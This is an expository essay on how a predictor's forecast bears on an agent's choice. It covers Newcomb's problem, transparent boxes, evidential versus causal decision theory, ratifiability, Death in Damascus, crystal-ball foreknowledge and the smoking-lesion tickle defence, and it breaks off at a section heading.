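# What a predictor's forecast tells you about your own choice

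## A forecast of your own choice: the problem and the terms

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. In most textbook cases, the agent's circumstances don't depend on her choice. For example, whether it rains doesn't depend on whether she packs an umbrella. A smaller group of cases includes a Predictor, a person or thing that forecasts the agent's choice before she makes it and acts on that forecast. These cases become stranger when the agent learns the forecast, or can work it out, before she chooses.

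Suppose a Predictor with an excellent track record hands an agent a card that reads "will take one box" before she has taken anything. The Predictor could not have observed her choice, which had not happened when it wrote the card. It could examine her history, perhaps her brain, and the way she tends to reason about problems of this kind. The card is therefore evidence first about whatever in her produces her choices, and it is evidence about this choice only through that. Theories of rational choice differ on what she should do with such evidence, and on one view she cannot use it at all while she is still deliberating.

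### Newcomb's problem

Nearly everyone in this literature starts from Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A Predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the Predictor is reliable, but she does not know what it forecast.

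| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two good arguments about Newcomb's problem reach opposite conclusions. Gardner printed Nozick's summary of them in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974). The first argument is that an agent should take one box, because the Predictor will almost certainly have foreseen her choice, so she will almost certainly leave with $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both. The second is that she should take both, because the million is already in the box or it is not, and either way taking both pays $1,000 more. Nozick warned against reading the second argument as an attempt to outwit the Predictor, since its proponents expect to leave with $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is right.

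Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 17 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, or denied that such a Predictor could exist, and five proposed some form of cheating.

Nozick wanted the Predictor to be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy were only 0.6. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that presumption was mistaken, and describes a Predictor that needs no exotic powers. It sorts people into categories by traits such as schooling and height, finds out how often people in each category take one box, and bases its forecasts on those rates. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55% do. Even with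 such coarse information, the Predictor can correctly forecast the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky offers a little support. They told 40 participants that a computer program had analysed their earlier choices in the session and forecast the next one. The program did not exist, and 65% took one box. The experimenters later found a simple rule, based on the earlier choices, that would have forecast about 70% of the answers correctly. Neal notes that this figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, since they picked the rule using the same 40 people. He thinks only a Predictor able to simulate the agent's thoughts could reach near-perfect accuracy.

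### When the agent can see the forecast

If the second box is transparent too, the agent sees either a million dollars or an empty box. The Predictor filled the box according to its forecast, so she can infer the forecast from the contents. This is the simplest case of a published forecast, meaning one that the agent sees before she chooses.

A player can know what is in the box even when it is opaque. Neal finds the same situation in a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle called Cassandra asks a game-show contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is, and her classmates have just scoffed at another contestant for taking one box. She can deduce that Cassandra forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty.

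When the agent can observe something relevant before she chooses, it helps to distinguish acts, decision procedures and policies. An *act* is what she does on this occasion. Her *decision procedure* is the disposition, reasoning or program that produces her acts. A *policy* is a rule that gives an act for each thing she might observe. With an opaque box she has nothing relevant to observe, so a policy amounts to an act. With transparent boxes she has four policies to choose from.

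| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Can a plain forecast of her act come true? |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Yes, if it is "one box" |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Yes, if it is "two boxes" |
| One box | Both boxes | Yes, whichever it is |
| Both boxes | One box | No |

Neal points out a problem with the policies in the last two rows. An agent with the third-row policy makes any forecast come true, and an agent with the fourth-row policy makes any forecast false, so a Predictor that simply forecasts the act and then lets people see the result can't be right about everyone. The usual fix is to change what the Predictor forecasts. It puts in the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box *on seeing the box full*. This is a conditional forecast, which is about what she would do on observing a stated thing, whether or not she ever observes it.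 The fix works, but an agent who finds the box empty is no longer looking at a forecast of the choice in front of her.

The agent's decision procedure matters because the Predictor works from it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose that the Predictor builds a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and bases its forecast on that representation. (They argue that the agent should ask which output of her procedure would be best, rather than which physical act would be, hence the name functional decision theory.) But Neal stresses that the agent has ample time to reconsider after the Predictor has filled the boxes, and that she may reach a conclusion she did not hold when she walked in. A forecast can therefore be right about how she is disposed to choose and wrong about what she does.

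### Two ways of valuing an act

An agent who follows either of the two standard theories chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

In evidential decision theory (EDT) the weights are probabilities conditional on the act. Armendt states the formula from Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965. Written for states of the world, it is

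V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here A is an act, S runs over the states the world might be in, P(S | A) is the agent's probability for S given that she does A, and U(A & S) is how much she values doing A in that state. V measures how welcome the news would be that she had done A. Let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, whichever act she takes, and count utility in dollars. Then

V(one-boxing) = R × 1,000,000

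V(two-boxing) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Under EDT, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R is greater than 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. At R = 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so a follower of EDT takes one box. The break-even point depends only weakly on the ratio of the prizes. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the break-even point would rise to 0.55.

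The Predictor's track record may not be the right value for R, because it is a frequency among other people, and the formula requires the agent's own probability given everything she knows about herself. If the Predictor is 90% accurate, she might suspect that she is among the 10% it gets wrong. Neal therefore counts a Newcomb problem as genuine only if nothing the agent knows moves her probability away from R. An agent who can see into both boxes fails that condition. If she sees the million, she values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, so as a follower of EDT she takes both. Many people who take one box evidently don't reason this way. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent.

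Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Of its several versions, David Lewis's has the most compact formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Its probability is not conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem two such hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full (call its probability p) and that it is empty, and nothing the agent does now can change which is true. So

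EU(one-boxing) = p × 1,000,000

EU(two-boxing) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 at every value of p. Making the box transparent only sets p to one or zero, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes in that version too.

Nozick used an example to show why someone might disregard the evidence that an act provides. A man knows that his father is one of two men. One carried a gene for a fatal disease together with an inherited leaning towards scholarship, and the other had neither. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing the academic life would show that he has the leaning, and so probably the gene. He signs up for baseball. Nozick called this "perfectly wild". The choice changes everyone's estimate of who the father is, including the man's own, but not who the father is. *Evidential and Causal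 Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, describes the dispute in similar terms: for advocates of CDT, the point of choosing is to bring about good outcomes, and one-boxing is merely good news. Nozick added that a clear case does not by itself decide an unclear one, since whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than the baseball case might also change the answer.

### From forecast to disposition to act

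Both calculations relate the forecast to the act but leave out the decision procedure that connects them. A small model with invented numbers includes it. Let D be the agent's disposition, F the forecast and A the act. D causes both F and A, and neither F nor A causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same order for an agent who has cultivated a habit of one-boxing, where the disposition prompts first the forecast and then the act.

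Say that half of all agents have a one-boxing disposition and half a two-boxing one. The forecast matches the disposition with probability 0.95. The act matches it with probability 0.9, since people sometimes talk themselves out of what they were inclined to do. Given the disposition, slips by the Predictor and slips by the agent are independent. An agent who knows nothing else about her own disposition now sees the forecast "one box". For the disposition,

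P(D = one | F = one) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

For the act there are two routes to one-boxing. Either the Predictor read her correctly and she acts in character, or it misread her and she acts out of character:

P(A = one | F = one) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The card has raised the probability of the disposition from 0.5 to 0.95, but the probability of the act only from 0.5 to 0.86. It is better evidence about her disposition than about what she will do, and the difference grows as her acts match her disposition less often. If they matched only half the time, the card would still raise the probability of the disposition to 0.95 but would leave the probability of the act at 0.5.

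In this model 0.86 is also the Predictor's track record, which an outsider would get by counting hits and misses. The outsider can't tell from the count alone whether the misses come from a Predictor that misreads people or from people who stray. Neal gives an extreme example of straying. Half of the agents use a randomizing device to pick one box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one to pick one box with probability 0.2. A Predictor that always identifies an agent's procedure correctly will still be right about the act only 80% of the time.

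Or suppose that the agent in the model sees the forecast "one box" and defiantly takes both boxes. The Predictor probably still judged her disposition correctly, and she acted against it. The probability that she was disposed to take one box is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68.

If she already knew her disposition, the card would be no further evidence about her act. An agent sure of her one-boxing disposition will take one box with probability 0.9 whichever card she gets. The disposition therefore *screens off* the forecast from the act. Her act would also be no further evidence about the forecast once she knew her disposition.

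### Where the forecast can fail her

All of this assumes that seeing the card does not change what the agent does. The 0.9 describes people who chose without seeing a card. Some people who see the forecast will respond to it, either by taking both boxes because the million is now certain or out of contrariness, so using a forecast may destroy the regularity that made it reliable. This resembles Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical measure tends to stop working once people base decisions on it. Neal raises a version in which people learn only the Predictor's accuracy. If they were told it is 0.7, they might behave so that no Predictor could do better than 0.65. If they were told 0.65, they might behave so that none could do better than 0.6, and so on down to chance. He doubts that this would happen and expects that some accuracy above 0.5005 would hold steady after people heard it,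 but he calls the question an empirical one.

A forecast can also be perfectly reliable but concern a situation other than the one the agent is in. Schwarz's example, Newcomb's Revenge, uses the same two boxes, but the demon who fills them has predicted what the agent would do in the *ordinary* Newcomb's problem, and it puts in the million only if she would take both boxes there. Someone committed to one-boxing in the ordinary problem can still take both boxes in this one, and will get $1,000, while a committed two-boxer who takes both gets $1,001,000. The demon has correctly forecast what each of them would do in the ordinary problem, but neither is facing that problem now. An agent with transparent boxes can be in a similar position. If she sees an empty box under the conditional rule, the Predictor forecast what she would do if she saw a full one, and it may have been right about that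 without forecasting what she will do now.

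## The causal view: the forecast is already fixed

A causal decision theorist can accept everything in the small model of disposition, forecast and act. But once the agent reads her card, nothing she does can change what the Predictor found in her or what it put in the box. The causal theorist therefore compares her possible acts only by what each would cause from then on.

### Dependency hypotheses

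David Lewis called the causal hypotheses in his formula *dependency hypotheses*. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision problems with accurate predictors, spells out such a hypothesis as a list of conditionals, one for each act the agent could choose. Two of them matter in Newcomb's problem:

- If I took one box I would get $1,000,000, and if I took both I would get $1,001,000.
- If I took one box I would get nothing, and if I took both I would get $1,000.

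In a passage that Neal quotes, Lewis (1981) called it "essential" to weight the hypotheses by the agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), not her credences given the act.

Suppose she did use credences given the act, with a Predictor that is right 99% of the time. She would give the hypothesis that the box is full a weight of 0.99 when evaluating one-boxing and 0.01 when evaluating two-boxing. One-boxing would then be worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same figures EDT gives, even though one-boxing does nothing to put the million dollars in the box.

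Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* gives an everyday example of the same difference. If you learn that you own a Rolex rather than a Timex, you should think it more likely that you are rich, because mostly rich people buy Rolexes. But buying one will make you poorer. Causal theorists think only the second fact matters when you are deciding whether to buy a watch. The philosopher Gallow reports that they accuse EDT of "managing the news".

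The agent's credence that the box is full can still change a lot while she deliberates. Let x be her credence that she will take one box. Before she sees any forecast, her credence that the box is full is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x). Once she sees the forecast, that credence becomes 1 or 0.

| Her situation | Credence that the box is full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast seen, x = 0.9 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $893,000 |
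| No forecast seen, x = 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| No forecast seen, x = 0.1 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| Sees the forecast "one box" | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Sees the forecast "two boxes" | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in every row. The forecast indicates roughly how much money she is about to receive, but it gives her no reason to choose differently.

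Causal theorists also use this reasoning to answer the taunt that one-boxers end up rich. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price, 2011) quotes a passage in which Lewis describes one-boxers as "richly pre-rewarded". The Predictor rewards people for how they were when it examined them, so two-boxers would not have been richer if they had left the $1,000 behind. Lewis did not expect this argument to convert anyone, and he called the dispute a standoff.

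### The friend behind the boxes

Nozick made the causal argument more vivid by imagining that the opaque box has an open back and that a friend of the agent is sitting behind it. The friend can see whether the million is there but isn't allowed to speak. Whether she sees the million or an empty box, she hopes the agent will take both boxes. If the opaque box is empty, taking only that box would leave the agent with nothing. The agent can work out what advice she would get from this better-informed friend who wants the best for her, and it seems strange to ignore that advice merely because the friend has to keep quiet.

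The argument relies on the sure-thing principle. If you would prefer an act whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it before you know the answer. The philosopher John Pollock, whom Neal discusses, used a similar case in which the Predictor relies on a gene. A participant can pay, perhaps $500, for a test that shows which variant she has, and so what is in the box. Pollock thought that she should take both boxes whatever the result, and therefore that she should save the $500 and take both boxes now.

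Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the participant faces different problems before and after the test. Her act is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, because afterwards she already knows what is there. He sees nothing wrong with choosing differently in the two situations, and he thinks that anyone who assumes otherwise has assumed that EDT is false. That seems logically right, but it has the drawback that an evidential theorist must be willing to act against advice she knows she would accept as soon as she heard the reasons for it. A published forecast gives her the same information that the friend has, so EDT and CDT disagree only until she sees it.

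### A Predictor that someone could build

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people argue about a Predictor without asking how it works. His own Predictor bases its forecasts on how often people in different categories one-box. It can't learn these rates by asking people what they would do, because answers to hypothetical questions are often wrong. Instead, it recruits people from each category and falsely tells them that they are facing a real Newcomb problem with a Predictor that is right, say, 70% of the time. It might bribe others to pose as past participants and vouch for it. Then it records which boxes the recruits take. If the rates would allow 70% accuracy, it can start making genuine forecasts. Otherwise, it tries again with new recruits and a lower figure until it can achieve the accuracy it claims.

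The Predictor must also be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In the example where 5% of a large category and 55% of a small one take one box, it would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers if it forecast the majority choice in each category. To make these rates equal, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small category and for about 14% of the large one, chosen at random, which makes it right about 77% of both groups.

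Several of Neal's conditions make the case a fair test of the two theories. Participants play only once and care only about their own winnings. They can't all be perfectly rational, because then they would all make the same choice and anyone could predict it. The hardest condition to meet is that nothing a participant knows should change how accurate she thinks the forecast is, given her act. This is hard because people know a great deal about themselves that no Predictor of this kind would know.

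The condition holds exactly if the participant has no idea which category she is in, which is plausible when the categories depend on things like brain volume or gene variants. It fails if she knows both her category and how often the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for people in it, because she then knows the probability that the box is full, and that probability is the same whichever act she chooses. Neal calculated what she should believe in cases between these extremes. Suppose the advertised accuracy is 0.7 and there are two categories, which hold 60% and 40% of people. If she knows her category but has no idea how its members tend to choose, she should put the Predictor's accuracy for someone like her at 0.727 in the larger category and 0.660 in the smaller. If she also has some trait that the Predictor ignores and only 20% of people share, the figure can fall to 0.56. The condition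 doesn't strictly hold in these cases, but even 0.56 is well above the 0.5005 at which EDT switches to one-boxing. Strong opinions about how people in her category choose can lower the figure further, and in one of his examples it drops to 0.29 for one of the acts.

Neal's argument for taking both boxes starts from a case that nearly everyone agrees on, much like Nozick's baseball player. A lesion causes some people to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm, so someone who enjoys it should smoke. Neal then changes the case so that the lesion influences which decision rule people follow, rather than how much they want a cigarette. This change is meant to block the reply that a smoker could detect the lesion by noticing her own desires. He thinks she should still smoke, and that the same reason applies to Newcomb's problem.

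His next step is an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which the Predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It puts the million in every participant's box if most people in the population would take one box, and in nobody's box if most would take two. Participants learn that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. A participant who starts with even odds and thinks of herself as typical should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority:

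P(full | she takes one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, the probability that her opaque box is empty is 0.8. EDT therefore seems to recommend one-boxing, just as it would with an individual Predictor of the same accuracy. But everyone in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

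This is a real difficulty for EDT. The participant's probabilities are the same in the personal and impersonal versions, so a follower of EDT can't take one box in the first and two in the second. Someone who takes one box for another reason could choose differently in the two versions. In the ordinary version, people who take one box actually tend to leave with more money, and she may think that this is what matters.

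To return to that ordinary version, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, what they read and where they worship. The Predictor might be using church lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant would have no idea which of these differences connects her choice to the forecast. But if she knew every causal connection, he argues, she would see that she should take both boxes, and this would be true whatever the connections turned out to be. So she should take both without knowing them. That is the sure-thing principle again, and Ahmed's reply applies to it as much as to the friend. What the concrete story does remove is the suspicion that the Predictor has some uncanny hold over the box. (For a Predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts, Neal believes that CDT itself recommends one box.)

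### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can ignore what she expects herself to do, because two-boxing is better whatever she expects. Fusco notes that the philosopher James Joyce has stressed how unusual this is. In other problems with a Predictor, the agent's expectations about her own choice can change which act looks best.

The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978). A traveller between Damascus and Aleppo learns that Death intends to collect her. Death follows an appointment book, written weeks in advance, that names the city where a forecast placed her. She will survive if she goes to the other city, and nothing she does now can change the book.

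Say that the book is right 99% of the time, and count survival as 10 and death as 0. Let q be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Then

P(the book says Aleppo) = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

EU(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.99 − 0.98q)

EU(Damascus) = 10 × (0.01 + 0.98q)

| Credence that she will go to Aleppo | Credence that the book says Aleppo | EU(Aleppo) | EU(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 8.92 | 1.08 |
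| 0.25 | 0.255 | 7.45 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.745 | 2.55 | 7.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 1.08 | 8.92 |

If she starts out fairly sure that she is going to Damascus, Aleppo looks much safer, so she begins to lean towards it. But her leaning is evidence that Aleppo is the city written in the book, so the further she leans, the more dangerous Aleppo looks. Past the halfway point, Damascus becomes the better choice. The two cities are equally attractive only at q = 0.5, because the payoffs are symmetrical and the book is equally accurate about both.

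The trouble depends on her not having seen the forecast. If Death showed it to her, her credence that it named a given city would go to 1 or 0 and stay there, and CDT would tell her to go to the city it didn't name.

### Ratifiability and equilibrium

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for decisions of this kind in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks at least as good as every alternative, supposing the agent has finally decided on it. The test assumes that she could decide on one act and then perform another, so the acts can still be compared after the decision.

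In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes Jeffrey's test. With a 99% accurate Predictor, an agent who has decided on one box should expect $990,000 from taking it and $991,000 from taking both, so her decision fails. If she has decided on two boxes, she should expect $11,000 from taking both and $10,000 from switching to one, so her decision passes. In Death in Damascus, neither choice passes. A traveller who has decided on Aleppo values going there at 0.1 and going to Damascus at 9.9, and the values are swapped for a traveller who has decided on Damascus.

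Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as happening in steps. At each step, as Fusco describes it, the agent compares each act with the status quo, which is the average value of her acts weighted by how likely she thinks she is to do them. She becomes more confident that she will do the acts that beat this average and less confident that she will do the others. Then she updates her beliefs about the forecast and repeats the comparison. At q = 0.1 in the table above, the status quo is worth about 1.86 and going to Aleppo 8.92, so q rises. The process stops at a *deliberational equilibrium*, where another round would change nothing, which in Death in Damascus is the even split.

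Joyce gave a reason for going through these steps instead of acting on the first calculation. If an agent believes she is rational and finds that Aleppo looks better, she has evidence that she will go there, and therefore that Death is waiting there. She gets this evidence from the calculation without further inquiry, and if she sets off before taking it into account, she is ignoring something that bears directly on whether she will live.

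Her beliefs are now stable, but she still has to stay or flee. *Cheating Death in Damascus* works through a version in which Death is never wrong, the agent is already in Damascus, her life is worth $1,000 to her and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. If she begins 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. In equilibrium, her credence that she will stay is 0.5005. Joyce thinks that she may then do either. Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT determines only what she should believe at this point, not what she should do. If she can toss a mental coin, she will want one that comes up "stay" 50.05% of the time. But Death can foresee how the coin will land, so she dies either way, and nearly half the time she also pays $1 for the journey.

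A causal theorist can fairly say that she has no way to survive in the story, so her death doesn't count against the theory. Spending a dollar to leave is harder to explain. Under EDT, she should stay, because she expects to die in either city and staying is free.

Equilibrium has another weakness, which shows up when forecasts reward an agent for doing as she expects. In an example of Fusco's, a very good Predictor, treated here as perfect, left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that you would take a free bus to Secaucus. If you begin 75% sure that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so Skyrms's process makes you more and more certain of staying, and you collect $10. If you had begun more than 40% sure of going, the process would have led you to go to Secaucus and collect $15. Both acts are ratifiable, and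 which one you choose depends on your initial beliefs. Fusco's remedy lets you move through beliefs that look worse for a while to reach the better equilibrium, which permits you to go to Secaucus but does not require it.

So ratifiability and equilibrium only partly fix the instability. A causal theorist can use them to reach a settled opinion about the forecast without knowing what the forecast is. But that opinion doesn't always determine what she should do, and when there are two equilibria, she may end up at the worse one. Her argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is unaffected, because her preference there never depended on what she expected to do.

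### Evidence from the future

In all these cases the forecast is based on facts about the agent's past. Price asks what a causal theorist should do with evidence that seems to come from the future, such as a reliable crystal ball.

Lewis had already said what to *believe* in such cases. According to his Principal Principle, your credences should normally match the objective chances. If you know a coin is fair, you should be 50% confident that it will land heads. He made an exception for evidence that bears directly on how the coin will land, which he called inadmissible. Someone who trusts a crystal ball should believe what it shows and ignore the chance.

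Price thinks this fits badly with Lewis's view of what to *do*. Suppose, using Newcomb's prizes, that an agent can take $1,000 or decline it. After she chooses, someone will toss a fair coin and pay her $1,000,000 if it lands heads. Her choice has no influence on the coin, but a crystal ball that is right 99% of the time has shown her that it will land heads if she declines the $1,000 and tails if she takes it. If she trusts the ball, she should be 99% confident of heads given that she declines and 1% confident of heads given that she doesn't. Declining then has an expected value of $990,000, and taking the money $11,000. Yet under CDT it seems she should take the money because she can't affect the coin, which would mean that Lewis wants her to believe the ball but ignore it when she decides.

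The difficulty arises only because what the ball shows depends on her act. If it simply showed heads, she would expect the million whatever she did, and according to both theories she should take the $1,000 as well. Price regards Newcomb problems as special cases of inadmissible evidence in which the information is conditional on the agent's acts.

Price proposes that we change our view of causation. If an agent's act really is evidence of this kind for an outcome, we should say that the outcome depends causally on the act, however odd that causation may be. EDT and CDT would then agree, recommending one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and both boxes in more realistic ones. A later paper, *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, also argues that the causal facts in Newcomb problems may not be what causal theorists assume, and traces the idea back to Nozick. Price expects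 readers to suspect a verbal trick, and the suspicion is reasonable, because a two-boxer who agrees to call the relation "causation" can still ask whether declining the $1,000 would affect the coin.

Gallow lists some of the replies causal theorists have given. Lewis thought that cases of foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern have proposed amendments to CDT that apply only when the agent has foreknowledge. Jack Spencer denies that certain kinds of foreknowledge are possible. A causal theorist might also say that if the later toss causes the image in the ball, causation is running backwards, and her theory can take account of that like any other causal influence. Nozick set backwards causation aside when he stated the original problem.

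Gallow argues in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that foreknowledge poses no new problem for CDT. On this view, some of the alleged problems are not problems, others are familiar ones in a new form, and the rest are problems for theories of *subjunctive supposition*, which describe what would have happened if someone had acted differently. CDT needs such a theory before it can evaluate anything. The paper's formula calculates an act's utility from your credence in each way the world might be, what would happen in that world if you did the act, and how desirable the result would be.

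The coin shows how much can depend on the second ingredient. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that she will take the $1,000. She expects about $11,000 on average, because the coin will probably land tails. If it would have landed the same way had she declined, declining would cost her $1,000. But the toss comes after her choice, so perhaps a different choice would have meant a fresh toss with even odds. Declining is then worth $500,000 on average, and CDT recommends it. On this second supposition, CDT also recommends declining if she is nearly certain that she will decline, since she expects $990,000 from declining and only $501,000 from taking the money. CDT gives opposite recommendations on the two suppositions, although the crystal ball and the agent's beliefs about it are the same.

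There is much less room for this kind of disagreement about Newcomb's problem, because when we ordinarily imagine that the agent had chosen differently, we keep the contents of the box the same.

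## The evidential view: your act is a sign of the forecast

Suppose a stranger watches the agent take only the opaque box. He knows how often the Predictor is right, so he becomes confident that the box is full, and even causal theorists agree that he should. The agent knows what she is about to do before the stranger sees it, and an evidential theorist thinks this is good evidence, which she should not ignore when weighing her options.

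Richard Jeffrey's theory allows an act to be evidence of the forecast because it treats acts as propositions, just as it treats facts about the box. Huttegger (2023) points out in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that an agent can then have a probability for her own act, and a probability that the box is full given that act.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) state the evidential principle for any hidden fact about the world, so it doesn't depend on an exotic Predictor. If an act is more likely when the fact holds than when it doesn't, the act is evidence for the fact, whether or not it influences the fact. They think situations like this are common, since spouses forecast each other's faithfulness and employers forecast whether their staff will be honest. These forecasters do better than chance, which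 is sufficient for EDT and CDT to disagree if the stakes are high enough.

An evidential theorist also has an answer to the argument that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. In a decision table, the states of the world should be independent of the acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the two theories part over what "independent" means. If it means causally independent, "full" and "empty" are acceptable states. If it means probabilistically independent, they aren't, because a full box is much more likely if the agent takes one box. She can redraw the table with states that have the same probability whatever she does:

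| | The forecast is right | The forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is better in both columns, so she has to consider how probable each column is. With a reliable Predictor, the first column is much more probable, which favours taking only one box.

### When the forecast is in view

This reasoning applies only while the agent doesn't know the forecast. Once she can see whether the box is full, her act gives her no further evidence about its contents, so a follower of EDT takes both boxes either way. A card that says "will take one box" has the same effect, as long as she is certain that the card is genuine and that the Predictor filled the box to match it.

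An agent must be nearly certain of what the box contains before EDT recommends taking both. Suppose the box has a frosted lid, and a glimpse through it is right 99% of the time, as is the Predictor. Assume that glimpses don't change how people choose. The agent started with even odds that the box was full, and the glimpse suggests that it is. If she takes one box, her act and the glimpse agree, and the probability that the box is full rises to 0.9999. If she takes both, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the probability is 0.5. One-boxing is therefore worth about $999,900 and two-boxing $501,000. EDT switches to two-boxing only when the glimpse is right about 99,999 times in 100,000.

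Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which the agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing. A follower of EDT would rather not look. If she doesn't look, she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she does, she knows she will take both boxes whatever she finds, and because looking is no evidence about the contents, she expects $501,000. By these figures, she would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking. A follower of CDT takes both boxes either way and doesn't care whether she looks.

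Ahmed can accept that she chooses differently once she knows what is in the box, but it is harder to defend paying to stay ignorant of something that bears directly on her choice. An evidential theorist can say that she is paying to avoid a choice she expects to make later, and that the information is harmless. But then she disagrees with her later self about what to do, although they want the same thing.

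### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The best-known objection to EDT is the smoking lesion case, which involves no Predictor. Neal began his argument for taking both boxes with this case. In it, smoking is harmless but is a sign of a lesion that causes cancer. EDT therefore seems to advise against smoking, even for someone who would enjoy it. Most people find this advice absurd, because abstaining does not remove a lesion.

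Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite, since everyone now knows that smoking does cause cancer. The parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and later makes them ill. Half of all people have it. When someone hands them a kitten, 80% of infected people pet it and 20% of healthy people do. Petting the kitten is worth 1 and the illness costs 10. Someone who pets the kitten has an 80% chance of being infected, and someone who doesn't has a 20% chance, so under EDT

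V(pet) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(don't pet) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

EDT recommends leaving the kitten alone. CDT uses a 50% chance of infection for both acts, so petting is worth −4 and not petting is worth −5.

The tickle defence is a reply on behalf of EDT. The parasite presumably gets people to pet kittens by making them want to, and the agent can notice whether she has this desire, the "tickle". Suppose she notices that she does, and this raises her probability of infection to 0.7. If the parasite affects her act only through this desire, then the desire screens off the act from the parasite. Her act gives her no further evidence of infection, and the probability stays at 0.7 whether or not she pets the kitten. Petting is then worth −6 and not petting −7, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should pet it.

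People don't always feel a convenient urge, and Neal's version rules one out by having the lesion change people's decision rule. Ellery Eells offered a more general defence in the early 1980s. He assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to act only by affecting her beliefs and desires, which then make the act look best to her. If she knows what she believes and wants, she can't learn anything more about the cause from the act. Huttegger calls such a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires a metatickle. Jeffrey's version doesn't need a hidden cause. In it, a rational agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and once she knows those, she learns nothing new from her act.

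*Metatickles and Ratificationism* distinguishes the metatickle defence of Jeffrey's theory from a conservative revision of it. Jeffrey's ratifiability test revises the theory by adding a condition that an act must meet. Defenders who use the metatickle argument keep EDT's formula and claim only that critics have put the wrong probabilities into it.

### How much self-knowledge the defence needs

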